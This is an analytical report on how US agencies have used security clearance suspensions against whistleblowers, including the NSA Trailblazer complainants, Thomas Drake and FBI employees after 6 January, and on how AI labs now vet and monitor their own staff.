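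Agencies do need the power to suspend an employee's access before they have proof, because they cannot leave a suspected spy's access in place for a year while investigators work. When the auditors recommended time limits in 1992, the Pentagon replied that cases differ too much in scope and complexity for firm deadlines, and agreed only to monitor the slow ones more closely. The Energy Department's experience weakens that objection. Within 10 days of a suspension, its managers had to ask headquarters for authority to hold a hearing. Headquarters had 30 days to respond, and the manager then had 30 days to send the employee a letter giving the reasons. The department did not always meet these deadlines, but in 14 of the 25 cases sampled the letter went out within three months.

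Suspending a critic on full pay may not get rid of him, because he can wait for a decision. The Marine Corps paid Gayl for about a year while he had no clearance, and the Office of Special Counsel intervened when it tried to stop his salary. If the Office had refused, as it apparently did with Barlow, Gayl would have gone without a salary until the Navy's adjudicators, who had no deadline, reached a decision.

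## National Security Agency employees who reported waste and illegal surveillance

In September 2002, four people asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate spending at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis had recently retired from the agency, and Diane Roark had overseen it as a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee. Thomas Drake, a senior manager still at the agency, supported them in confidence. The inspector general's auditors agreed with much of what they said. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five for evidence of leaks to newspapers, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake.

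### The quarrel over Trailblazer

By 1999 Binney, Loomis and Wiebe had built ThinThread, a prototype that searched digital traffic for links between suspects and discarded the rest. Patrick Eddington, who followed the affair as a congressional aide and later for the Cato Institute, writes that Roark steered about $3 million to the project. General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger programme that relied on contractors. In Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*, Eddington puts Trailblazer's cost at more than $1 billion.

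In his memoir, which Eddington quotes but disputes, Hayden wrote that the agency had tried ThinThread at a listening station in Washington State, where it took months to train on a single target and produced too many false alarms. His best technical people told him it was elegant but "just wouldn't scale". He also objected that the inventors were, in his view, lobbying a congressional staffer to reverse internal decisions that had gone against them. According to Eddington, Hayden warned the workforce in April 2000 against taking such arguments to Congress. The NSA stopped developing ThinThread three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

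By Loomis's account, managers put parts of ThinThread into a warrantless surveillance programme after the September 11 attacks, leaving out the software meant to protect Americans' privacy. The three men retired at the end of October and tried but failed to get the congressional inquiry into the attacks to hear them. Drake also objected to the surveillance. According to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016), he took his concerns to senior NSA officials and then to members and staff of Congress. The complaint to the inspector general, however, alleged waste, fraud and abuse in Trailblazer.

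### What the auditors found

The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004, with Drake as a key source, and issued a classified report in December 2004. Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the redacted version released in 2011, which concluded that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. The auditors added that the agency might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Eddington, who obtained a less redacted copy in 2017, says it shows that the auditors thought ThinThread was the better solution and that managers had deliberately excluded it as an alternative.

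Some accounts claim more than the released text supports. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), in the version released in 2016, lists among the complainants' allegations that the NSA "disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs" and modified or suppressed studies. Much of the discussion that follows is blacked out. Type Investigations (2013) reports these allegations as the auditors' findings. The auditors do cite a July 2001 study, ordered by the House Intelligence Committee, that found Trailblazer poorly executed and too expensive.

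The NSA rejected two of the report's six recommendations, agreed only in part with the rest, and said the draft omitted important information and contained wrong or misleading statements. Some evidence in the audit also supports Hayden. NSA testers who examined ThinThread in March 2002 reported that it had no programme plan, user manual or process for tracking software changes, and that a shortage of skilled staff was a serious risk to deployment. These defects suggest that ThinThread was not ready to run across the whole agency when the NSA dropped it, though they are ordinary in a prototype and fixing them would have cost far less than Trailblazer.

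The audit barely addressed the surveillance. According to emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, a blog post on the released version, privacy protections do not seem to have been a significant part of the review. The employees had used the permitted channel, and the audit confirmed their complaint about waste, but nobody had ruled on their complaint that the surveillance was illegal.

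Many of the NSA employees and contractors whom the auditors interviewed asked them not to reveal their names "for fear of management reprisal".

### The leak inquiry

In December 2005 The New York Times reported that the NSA had been monitoring Americans' international communications without warrants, and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into the leak. The Baltimore Sun was meanwhile publishing stories about Trailblazer, and the FBI came to suspect the five of being sources for those too. Some of the waste was already public. A January 2006 Sun article drew on a declassified NSA inspector general's report about poor oversight and overpaid contractors, according to IRE, an association of investigative journalists.

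FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark in July 2007, and Drake's on 28 November. That day the NSA suspended Drake's clearance indefinitely, as the Pentagon had done with Barlow's and Gayl's. He resigned the following April to avoid dismissal. The three retired men have said they also lost their clearances, which ended any chance of contract work for intelligence agencies. All four complainants denied leaking classified information, and prosecutors never charged them.

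At least part of the Times story probably came from someone else. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had telephoned the newspaper about the surveillance programme. He had no connection with the Trailblazer complaint, and prosecutors did not charge him either.

### What Drake did and what prosecutors alleged

Drake did talk to a reporter. According to the 2010 District of Maryland indictment, *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake*, their contact began between November 2005 and February 2006, after "Person A" gave him contact details for "Reporter A". The indictment describes Person A as a congressional staffer who had retired in May 2002, which fits Roark. The grand jury alleged that Drake used an alias and encrypted email, exchanged hundreds of messages with the reporter, met her no more than six times, and commented on drafts of her articles. He allegedly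 pasted text from NSA documents into a blank file so that it printed without classification markings, and later shredded papers because he knew the FBI was investigating.

Five of the ten counts accused him of keeping classified documents at home, one of obstructing justice and four of lying to FBI agents, including by saying he had never given the reporter anything classified. None accused him of giving anyone classified information. Together the counts carried up to 35 years in prison.

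According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the retention charges concerned documents connected with Drake's help to the auditors. His lawyers complained to the inspector general in December 2010 that the charges rested "in part, or entirely" on information he had given that office, Democracy Now! reports. Prosecutors answered that he kept the papers to supply a newspaper and had no permission to keep classified material at home for any reason. Both accounts could fit the same papers, because a witness keeping copies to support his evidence would have much the same documents at home as a source preparing the next story.

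In February 2011 prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence of "whistleblowing" and "overclassification", according to the case files listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Thomas A. Drake*. They also opposed disclosing the inspector general's documents. The legal argument for excluding motive is respectable, since a good reason for keeping a secret document is not normally a defence. But a jury that heard nothing about the audit would have had only one explanation for why the papers were in Drake's house.

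The case against Drake never reached a jury. According to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*, the judge ruled that Drake could not defend himself unless the government revealed details of a telecommunications collection programme, and the government instead withdrew the evidence behind several central charges. The documents in two other counts had either been marked unclassified when Drake opened them or been declassified since.

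On 9 June 2011 Drake agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. He admitted using the NSA's network to obtain official information for someone not authorised to have it, but the offence did not require the information to be classified. The judge dismissed all ten counts, sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and criticised the government for taking more than two years after the search to indict him.

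| Person | Whom they told | What the government alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binney, Wiebe and Loomis | The inspector general; they also approached a congressional inquiry | Suspected of leaking to the press | Homes searched, no charges |
| Roark | The inspector general, after years of questioning NSA officials for Congress | Suspected of leaking; apparently the indictment's Person A | Home searched, no charges |
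| Drake | NSA superiors, Congress and the auditors, then a reporter | Kept classified documents, destroyed evidence and lied | Ten counts dismissed, guilty plea to a misdemeanour |

Drake did commit a breach, though a much smaller one than prosecutors described, and a newspaper story seems to have prompted the inquiry three years after the complaint. Both points weigh against a simple claim of reprisal. The claim is stronger when Drake's treatment is compared with that of Tamm, who had admitted calling the Times about a far more sensitive programme and was not charged.

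### John Crane's claim

John Crane rose to assistant inspector general at the Pentagon before the inspector general's office dismissed him in 2013. Drake had asked the office to keep his part anonymous. In May 2016 Crane alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied about this to a federal judge. The Washington Examiner's *Claim* reports Crane's further allegation that officials gave the complainants' names to FBI agents investigating the 2005 leak.

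If Crane is right, the disclosure probably broke the law as well as a promise. The Inspector General Act forbids an inspector general to reveal, without consent, the identity of an employee who complains, unless disclosure is unavoidable. The statute covers employees, and Drake was the only one of the five still employed by the government when they complained. The audit report also carries a notice for the Pentagon's fraud hotline, which promises that each caller's identity is "fully protected".

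Officials' responses mainly concerned the missing records. During the prosecution, the Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper documents about Drake's cooperation had been destroyed under "a standard document destruction policy", the South China Morning Post reports. According to Crane, Henry Shelley, the inspector general's lawyer, said the office had destroyed them inadvertently. The NSA denied retaliating against Drake.

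In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that had helped Gayl, found enough in the allegations to refer them to the Justice Department's inspector general. Its letter named Shelley and Lynne Halbrooks, a former acting inspector general, according to Government Executive (2016). The Justice Department's inspector general cleared the Pentagon staff in April 2018 (Government Executive, 2018). Crane sent a rebuttal that August.

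That result weakens Crane's account of the records but does not show who exposed Drake. The referral concerned false statements about destroyed documents and obstruction of an investigation. A letter from the National Archives (2018) cites the resulting report by a title that mentions only the destruction of audit documents. Nobody seems to have published a finding on whether the names went to the FBI.

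Crane was well placed to know, as a senior investigator in the Pentagon inspector general's office from 2004 to 2013, but he was also in a dispute with the office over his dismissal. Government Executive's *A Whistleblower's Case Against Pentagon IG Stalls in Interagency Stalemate* (2017) reports that his retaliation complaint stalled in October 2017 because the Office of Special Counsel said conflicting laws prevented further action.

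The FBI had other ways of identifying the five. Hayden had known for years that Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark opposed him, so the NSA could have named them without opening any file. Drake was harder to identify, but he had complained to his superiors, and agents searched Roark's home four months before they searched his. Her papers or emails could have led them to him. Crane's allegation matters most for Drake, since the FBI would have learned little new about the other four from the complaint file.

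### A psychological ground: Russell Tice

Russell Tice, an intelligence analyst, lost his clearance although nobody publicly accused him of mishandling secrets. In 2001 he had reported his suspicion that a colleague at the Defense Intelligence Agency was spying for China. After moving to the NSA, he raised the matter again in 2003, and the agency ordered a psychological evaluation. Its psychologist found signs of paranoia, though Tice says a routine evaluation less than a year earlier had found nothing wrong. The NSA suspended his clearance, then revoked it and dismissed him in 2005.

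Tice later became known as a critic of NSA surveillance and said he had spoken to The New York Times. But he went public after he lost his clearance, so if the revocation was retaliation, it was most likely for his report about the colleague.

Security officials have a legitimate interest in mental health because some conditions impair judgement. But an employee's belief that a colleague is a spy or that managers are persecuting them may be a symptom, and it may also be true. A psychologist can't tell which without access to the counter-intelligence file. The diagnosis is also harder to contest than a rule violation, because an employee can show that others emailed documents home but can hardly show that others had the same state of mind. The most useful check would be an opinion from a clinician the agency did not choose.

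### How a complaint can identify a suspect

People looking for a leaker usually ask who knew the information and who had a reason to reveal it. They can find both answers in a complaint file, because complainants have to show that they know the programme and explain what they think is wrong with it. The file may also list the documents they hold. If Drake's lawyers were right, papers connected with the audit became the basis of criminal charges against him. Crane called the protections a "trap" for Drake, according to Fortune's *Edward Snowden Might Have Had No Choice But to Leak* (2016).

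It is reasonable to suspect complainants of leaking, but the suspicion is usually wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 400 people know about a programme, five of them have complained about it, and investigators think a complainant is ten times as likely to leak as anyone else. It makes sense to start with those five, but the chance that the leaker is among them is only about 11 percent, because any of the other 395 people could also be responsible. Investigators who search the five homes will probably not find the leaker, though they may well find a document that an employee should not have kept.

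The inference that someone who complained also leaked is stronger when the complaint and the leak concern the same subject. The Trailblazer complaint was about waste, so it was weak evidence of who had told the Times about surveillance and better evidence of who was talking to the Sun. Drake was talking to the Sun, so the suspicion about him was correct in that respect. An inspector general who refused to help would have protected a real source as well as a witness.

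An organisation can limit the damage by keeping complaint files away from leak investigators, but that is difficult when one office handles both complaints and leaks, or when the two offices answer to the same lawyers. Auditors also have to record witnesses' names, because someone must go back to the witnesses if the agency disputes the draft, as the NSA did here. The same problem arises outside government. OpenAI's leak inquiry in 2024 reached a researcher who, by his own account, had sent board members a memo about weak security.

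## The FBI suspensions of 2022 and the rules against retaliatory clearance decisions

In October 2012, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which forbids federal officials to retaliate for a protected disclosure by acting against the person's security clearance. Congress put a similar rule into law in 2014. Neither rule did much to help a group of FBI employees who came under suspicion after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Marcus Allen, whose case is the best documented, went 27 months without pay before the bureau restored his clearance.

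### What the rules protect

President Obama issued the directive *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012) because Congress had repeatedly failed to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence staff, according to *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012). The directive bans retaliatory dismissals, demotions and transfers at intelligence agencies, excluding the FBI. It also bans retaliatory clearance decisions across the whole executive branch, including the FBI.

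The employee must reasonably believe that wrongdoing, which includes gross mismanagement, occurred. The employee must also report it to the right person, such as a supervisor in the direct chain of command, the agency's inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence. A report to a member of Congress counts only if it goes through a procedure that begins with an inspector general.

The statute, section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers contractors' staff as well as government employees. In 2022 Congress widened it to protect people who report mismanagement even when it is not gross. Congress is still not a listed recipient for direct reports, but the statute provides that nothing in it authorises a clearance action against someone who lawfully informs Congress.

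| | PPD-19 | Section 3341(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | Covered, with no waiting period | No appeal in the first year, or for longer if the agency head certifies a risk of imminent harm |
| Who reviews the claim | The agency's inspector general, then possibly an external panel | The agency, after an inspector general's fact-finding, then the Director of National Intelligence |
| Result of a successful claim | A recommendation to the agency head | Corrective action, including back pay and up to $300,000 in damages |
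| Courts | No enforceable right | No right to judicial review |

The inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene the three-member external panel, chairs it, and picks two other inspectors general, neither from the agency that did the first review. The panel has 180 days to complete its review. If it finds a reprisal, the agency head must "carefully consider" its recommendation and report back within 90 days, but may reject the recommendation.

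### How a claim is decided

Under the statute, the employee wins if the protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the clearance decision, unless the agency shows that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. A contributing factor is easy to show. Investigators who borrow the ordinary whistleblower rules ask only whether the disclosure tended to affect the decision in any way, and they usually infer that it did if the deciding official knew about the disclosure and acted within two years of it.

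The same-decision test therefore decides most contested claims. The agency must show that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. In a clearance case it must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In an ordinary federal whistleblower case it needs clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard. If an investigator thought there was a 60 percent chance that the agency would have acted anyway, the agency would win a clearance case but lose an ordinary one.

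Under the statute, reviewers must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the particular threat to national security. Read naturally, this applies to how dangerous the conduct was, not to whether the agency would really have acted on it. In the imaginary case of Ruth Adler, the engineer who emailed a restricted spreadsheet home, a reviewer would have to accept her laboratory's view that this was a serious risk, but could still ask why no one had objected when nine of her colleagues took the same risk. The laboratory might reply that her spreadsheet was more sensitive than theirs, and the deference rule would make that answer hard to reject.

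Adler might have to wait a long time to make that argument, because the statute allows no appeal against an investigative suspension that lasts a year or less. Her suspension lasted eleven months. Gayl's lasted about a year and would have been on the borderline. PPD-19 has no such waiting period, so Adler could use it sooner, but it offers her only a recommendation.

There seems to be no public, government-wide count of how many claims succeed. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, wrote on ClearanceJobs that in his experience, victories under PPD-19 are "few and far between". He also found that agencies tend to give in quickly once an employee finds incriminating emails. If that is typical, a count of formal findings would leave out many of the strongest cases, because they end in settlements.

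### A withdrawal that passed the test

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Reprisal by an Office of Public Safety, Resources Protection, and Emergency* (2020) describes a case in which the test favoured the agency. An employee with a Top Secret clearance had filed two discrimination complaints against a supervisor, in 2017 and 2018. The department withdrew the clearance in late 2018, and the employee alleged reprisal.

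The employee had briefly managed a colleague, who left in 2016. In early 2017 the employee started getting email reminders to take the annual managers' training. The supervisor realised that the job description was out of date and asked the personnel office to remove the management role. About a week later, the supervisor learned of the first complaint. The personnel office ran the new description through a standard scoring tool, which rated the job as low risk and not sensitive. That rating should have ended the clearance automatically, but nobody told the security office.

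In 2018 the employee asked for medical leave. The supervisor asked security staff whether a health problem had to be reported, learned that it did, and reported it, adding that the employee had never handled classified material. Security staff decided that the health problem did not matter, but they withdrew the employee's clearance because the employee did not need access to classified material.

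The investigators found that the employee had met every element of a reprisal claim. Discrimination complaints counted as protected disclosures, the supervisor knew about both, and the withdrawal came about six months after the supervisor learned of the second. They then considered three factors that courts use for the same-decision test:

- The department had strong evidence, since the job had stopped needing a clearance in 2017.
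- They found no sign of animus. The supervisor never asked what had happened to the clearance, and learned that it was gone only after the employee had left the department.
- They found no comparable employees who had not complained, so they relied on the department's having followed its normal procedure.

They concluded that the department had met even the clear and convincing standard, which is higher than the statute requires. That seems right, mainly because the supervisor asked for the change before knowing about any complaint. The report doesn't explain why the supervisor's message to the security office mentioned "the office's need to engage [the employee] on the classified side", which is hard to reconcile with a finding that the job needed no access. But the scoring tool had produced that finding more than a year earlier, and the employee confirmed never having used the clearance.

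Under Clinton's 1995 order, a finding that someone no longer needs access is conclusive. The Interior investigators could still examine such a finding because PPD-19 defines eligibility to include need-to-know. Without that definition, an agency could easily avoid the ban on retaliatory revocations by finding that an employee no longer needed access.

### Marcus Allen's suspension

Allen was a staff operations specialist in the FBI's office in Charlotte, North Carolina, and had run background checks in hundreds of cases related to 6 January. In September 2021 he circulated an email with material casting doubt on the official account of that day. In a letter to Congress, quoted in a CNN story carried by KTVZ, the FBI objected that he had urged colleagues to use discretion in pursuing leads about the attack.

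Most public information about the inquiry comes from Empower Oversight's *Complaint of Reprisal Against Federal Bureau of Investigation Employee* (2024). The whistleblower group, which also represented Allen, filed it for a supervisor in the FBI's Security Division who had taken over his case. According to the complaint, the division opened the inquiry on 19 October 2021 under the guideline on allegiance to the United States. Allen's manager in Charlotte thought a talk with Allen had settled the matter, but changed his mind when Allen refused to say whether he had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Everyone the investigator interviewed said Allen had never given them cause to doubt his allegiance.

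| Date | What happened, by Empower Oversight's account |
|---|---|
| After the interviews | The first investigator concludes that a suspension is not warranted. A superior overrules the investigator, reassigns the case and moves the investigator to a less prestigious unit |
| 10 January 2022 | The FBI suspends Allen's clearance in a letter that does not mention the vaccine |
| February 2022 | His pay stops |
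| September 2022 | A later investigator finds too little evidence to revoke the clearance |
| Winter 2022–23 | Adjudicators return the file for the same reason. New interviews show that Allen missed damaging information in two of his hundreds of background checks |
| 9 May 2023 | The FBI revokes the clearance |
| 18 May 2023 | Allen testifies to a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government |

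This is one side's account, and the supervisor behind it had his own retaliation claim. But it quotes interview records and gives exact dates, which the inspector general could check.

The FBI gave different reasons. It told Congress that it had revoked the clearances of three employees who had taken part in the attack or expressed views that called their allegiance into question, according to a news report that Empower Oversight (2024) reposted. *FBI Whistleblower Regains Security Clearance Following Jan 6. Claims*, from the local radio station WCBM, quotes the FBI's finding that Allen had shown "questionable judgment, unreliability, and unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations". That phrase comes almost word for word from the personal conduct guideline, so by 2023 the FBI's case had spread beyond allegiance. The bureau also suspected Allen of withholding relevant information about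 a suspect. The supervisor thought this was speculation, because nobody could say why Allen had missed the information.

On 31 May 2024 the FBI restored Allen's clearance. Under a settlement, he received 27 months of back pay and benefits, withdrew his complaints and lawsuit, and resigned. His lawyer, Tristan Leavitt, called it "total vindication". According to a Politico story reposted by Empower Oversight (2024), the FBI official who signed the reinstatement letter wrote that the original concerns had been investigated and "sufficiently mitigated". That is not an admission that the concerns were unjustified.

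### Whether Allen was a whistleblower

Empower Oversight says the suspension and revocation of Allen's clearance were retaliation. The FBI and House Democrats disputed that Allen and the others who testified with him were whistleblowers. Under the statute, whether Allen was one depends mostly on his email.

Allen told the House subcommittee that he had forwarded the information to "my superiors and others". His superiors were permitted recipients, but the others probably were not. To be protected, the email also had to contain information he reasonably believed was evidence of wrongdoing. An allegation that officials had misled Congress would probably qualify, but mere doubt about the official account of a riot probably would not.

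If the email was protected, the FBI would have had difficulty passing the same-decision test. The Interior Department could point to the rewritten job description, which was separate from the complaints. The FBI had opened its inquiry into Allen partly because of the email, so it would have had to show that his refusal to state his vaccination status was enough on its own. But the inquiry concerned his allegiance, the suspension letter did not mention the vaccine, and the missed background information surfaced only about a year after the suspension. If the email was not protected, Allen had no retaliation claim over it, however badly the FBI had treated him. Nobody decided whether it was protected, because he withdrew his complaints.

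The FBI had reason to worry that an employee who doubted the official account of a crime, and who checked the backgrounds of its suspects, might overlook evidence against them. But it could have moved Allen to other cases at once, which would have dealt with the risk to its investigations without a finding about his loyalty. The evidence suggests that he should have kept his clearance, but it is much less clear whether he was a whistleblower. His settlement supports his case only modestly, because the FBI gave up little by restoring the clearance of a man who was about to resign.

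The Justice Department settled eight more of Empower Oversight's FBI cases in August 2025, according to the group's *FBI Whistleblower Settlements* (2025). These settlements are weaker evidence than Allen's, which was reached under President Biden. Empower Oversight says the eight cases involved "the political weaponization of government", a charge that the new administration had made itself.

### Suspended without pay, and without an appeal

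Most federal agencies can keep paying an employee whose clearance is suspended, as the Marine Corps did with Gayl for about a year. The FBI requires every employee to hold a Top Secret clearance, so suspended employees there go on indefinite unpaid leave and cannot enter the bureau's buildings. They need the FBI's permission to take another job, according to Empower Oversight.

The Justice Department's inspector general examined this practice after receiving retaliation complaints. Horowitz (2024), in *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections*, found that the department had no procedure for the appeal that the statute provides after a year's suspension. Its rules let employees complain of retaliation only after a revocation was final, which could take several years. The department also ignored the requirement to let people who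 allege retaliation keep their jobs, where practicable, during the review.

When Horowitz asked the FBI for figures, it told him that it had suspended 106 employees' clearances for six months or longer in the previous five years. On average, 527 days passed before the FBI made a decision or the employee left. The average is high partly because it excludes suspensions of less than six months, and the figures include people who never reported anything. Still, they show that a year's wait was normal in the longer cases, so the one-year appeal could have mattered to many people if it had existed.

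Horowitz described an employee whom the FBI suspended without pay for about 15 months before revoking his clearance. The bureau then took another four months to give him the information behind the decision. He had been unpaid for more than two years and was still waiting for the bureau to reconsider. The dates fit Allen's case, though Horowitz did not name the man. Another Empower Oversight client retired while his appeal was pending. The group told the inspector general that it had received only some of the documents it needed, and that the FBI had not answered its request for more time (Empower Oversight (2024)).

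Horowitz warned that officials could misuse this system by suspending an employee's clearance, knowing that months without pay might make the person resign. He did not find that anyone had done so, and wrote that his memo did not judge any individual claim. The Washington Times (2024) nevertheless reported that he had revealed FBI retaliation against whistleblowers. Senator Charles Grassley, whose letter the newspaper was covering, complained of a chilling effect on employees who feared long unpaid leave with little chance of appeal.

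The FBI acknowledged that its written policy left out the appeal and promised to add it. It told Horowitz that it would be hard to find other work for people without a clearance. It also admitted it had stopped sending the department monthly reports on suspensions longer than 90 days, apparently during the pandemic, and said it would resume them. The Drug Enforcement Administration, another Justice Department agency, argued that it had met the requirement because staff on unpaid suspension are still government employees. Horowitz replied that this status becomes untenable when a suspension without pay has no time limit.

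The Department of Justice accepted all of Horowitz's recommendations. On 7 June 2024 it issued interim guidance, which it described in a letter to Grassley. The guidance required bureaus to tell suspended employees about the one-year appeal, look for jobs they could do without a clearance, and justify in writing any indefinite suspension beyond six months. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (November 2024) recommended that Horowitz's office do more to make FBI employees aware of their rights.

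Reassignment is the most useful of these changes because it would keep an employee on salary during the year in which the statute allows no appeal. Without pay, a suspended agent with a mortgage might have to resign long before anyone considered the claim. But the guidance required reassignment only where feasible, and let the bureaus decide when it was.

### Questions about politics and vaccines

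In June 2024 Empower Oversight gave the inspector general documents about another FBI employee whose clearance the bureau had revoked. He had entered a restricted area near the Capitol on 6 January. Investigators working from typed outlines had asked three of his co-workers whether he had voiced support for President Trump, objected to COVID-19 vaccination or said he would attend on 6 January, and whether they knew he had been at a gun-rights demonstration.

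Berthiaume (2026), the Justice Department's acting inspector general, judged in *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Practices and Procedures* that some of the Security Division's questions were too vague and broad, and intruded unnecessarily on activities that the Constitution may protect. He found more such questions in other files, including whether an employee had discussed religion with co-workers and whether someone had read *Mein Kampf*. Investigators had no written guidance on such subjects, and their supervisors and lawyers gave the interviews too little attention. He recommended training, legal advice, closer supervision, and higher-level approval before the division opens this kind of investigation.

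He thought some of these questions were proper. The guidelines cover sympathy with people who use force against the government, so an investigator may ask about other rallies where people committed crimes, but asking about every rally goes too far.

Accounts differ on how often investigators asked questions unrelated to the guidelines. The FBI's Inspection Division reviewed 1,216 security investigations from January 2021 to July 2024 and found 22 in which investigators may have done so. Berthiaume found no evidence that such questions were routine. Empower Oversight's client, the supervisor in the Security Division, said they were very common when he arrived in April 2022.

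Both could be right. The 1,216 files cover every kind of security concern, including cases where nobody would have a reason to ask about politics. If only 60 of them concerned protests or political views, 22 would be more than a third of those. The FBI also did the counting itself, from written records, so it would have missed any question that an investigator asked aloud but did not write down. Even so, fewer than 2 percent of all investigations falls well short of a general purge of conservatives.

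That supervisor lost his own clearance on 20 September 2023, the day after he complained to the inspector general about how his superiors were handling cases. By his account, investigators showed him a picture of an office email advertising "Lunch and Coloring" and yoga, which a former agent had posted online. He admitted sending it to a friend inside the FBI but denied sending it to the former agent, and passed a polygraph test about that denial. The suspension letter cited unauthorised release of information, although the investigators had also mentioned his performance and his "attitude". The FBI had separately suspended him for seven days over a confrontation at an office lift, so he may have had a poor reputation for other reasons. But if his account is accurate, the timing of the suspension and the triviality of the leak suggest a pretext.

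### Polygraphs under new leadership

Kash Patel, who had accused the FBI of political bias, became its director in February 2025. In July The New York Times reported that the bureau had greatly increased its use of polygraphs and had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about Patel. In one case, the bureau made officials take the test to find out who had told the press that Patel had asked for a service weapon. The newspaper's unnamed sources said dozens of people had been asked to take a test, but did not know how many had been questioned about Patel. The FBI declined to comment.

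That month, Michael Feinberg, a senior agent in Norfolk, Virginia, described a similar experience under his own name in Lawfare, an online legal journal. He wrote that his superior told him to expect a polygraph about his friendship with Peter Strzok, an agent whom the FBI had dismissed in 2018 over messages critical of Trump. Feinberg resigned instead. His first-hand account gives only his side, and nobody seems to have published an independent finding on it.

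The FBI has a sound reason to look for leakers, and the question about the service weapon concerned a leak. But whether an official has criticised the director has nothing to do with protecting secrets. The question about criticism resembles the earlier one about support for Trump, except that the bureau now put it to the suspected critics themselves and used a polygraph, whose accuracy many scientists doubt. The guidelines had not changed, and investigators had as much discretion as before.

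Someone who fails a test can lose their clearance, as happened to Lee, the FBI employee whose constitutional claims the D.C. Circuit refused to hear in 2024. PPD-19 would not help most of these officials either. The directive protects only reports of wrongdoing made to the right people, and a remark that the director is unfit for the job is an opinion. An employee could claim its protection for telling the inspector general that Patel was breaking the law, but not for complaining about him to a colleague.

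## What AI labs now check and monitor in their own staff

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the evidence. AI labs had begun to vet and monitor their staff more closely at least two years earlier, and the arrest gives them a reason to go further. Their security teams do much the same work as a government security office, but few of the rules on clearances apply to them.

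### The recorder and the earlier warnings

OpenAI's security staff found the recorder behind a television on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Investigators think it had been there for two days. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. He had allegedly searched for meeting rooms and executives' schedules in a productivity tool, and a chatbot account linked to his spouse contained questions about concealing a recorder. On 5 October he allegedly looked behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in his bag that day. OpenAI dismissed him. The company says it has no sign that he improperly reached customer data, source code or model weights, the numerical values that determine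 how a model behaves.

The charge is narrower than espionage. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* says the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. But according to a November Reuters story carried by NDTV, he was allegedly in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in the kingdom. If so, his motive could as easily have been commercial as political.

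Some of OpenAI's former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had complained to the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Some of those who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

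OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August. The sources are anonymous, but their complaint has some outside support from the security firm Hacktron AI, which said that three of its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July and reached the shared repository.

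Insiders can also dissent by demanding tighter security, including more access control. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He gave it to some board members after a hacker got into the company's Slack. OpenAI dismissed him the next year.

The years of loose access also make later accusations harder to judge. If a company let hundreds of people open a document in 2024, then accuses one of them in 2026 of having read it without need, it is punishing conduct it used to tolerate. The first of the four questions to ask about any case is whether the employer previously tolerated the same conduct, and at a lab that has just tightened its rules the answer will often favour the employee.

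### Offices, code and hiring checks

OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other Meta staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These details come from *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting that cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

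Anthropic announced similar measures in 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* lists "multiple clearance levels" for employees, role-based permissions, and office sweeps for surveillance devices. Anthropic borrowed the word "clearance" from government, but its levels are the company's own access tiers. The company also planned to reward staff for reporting risks internally, much as government vetting depends on colleagues' reports.

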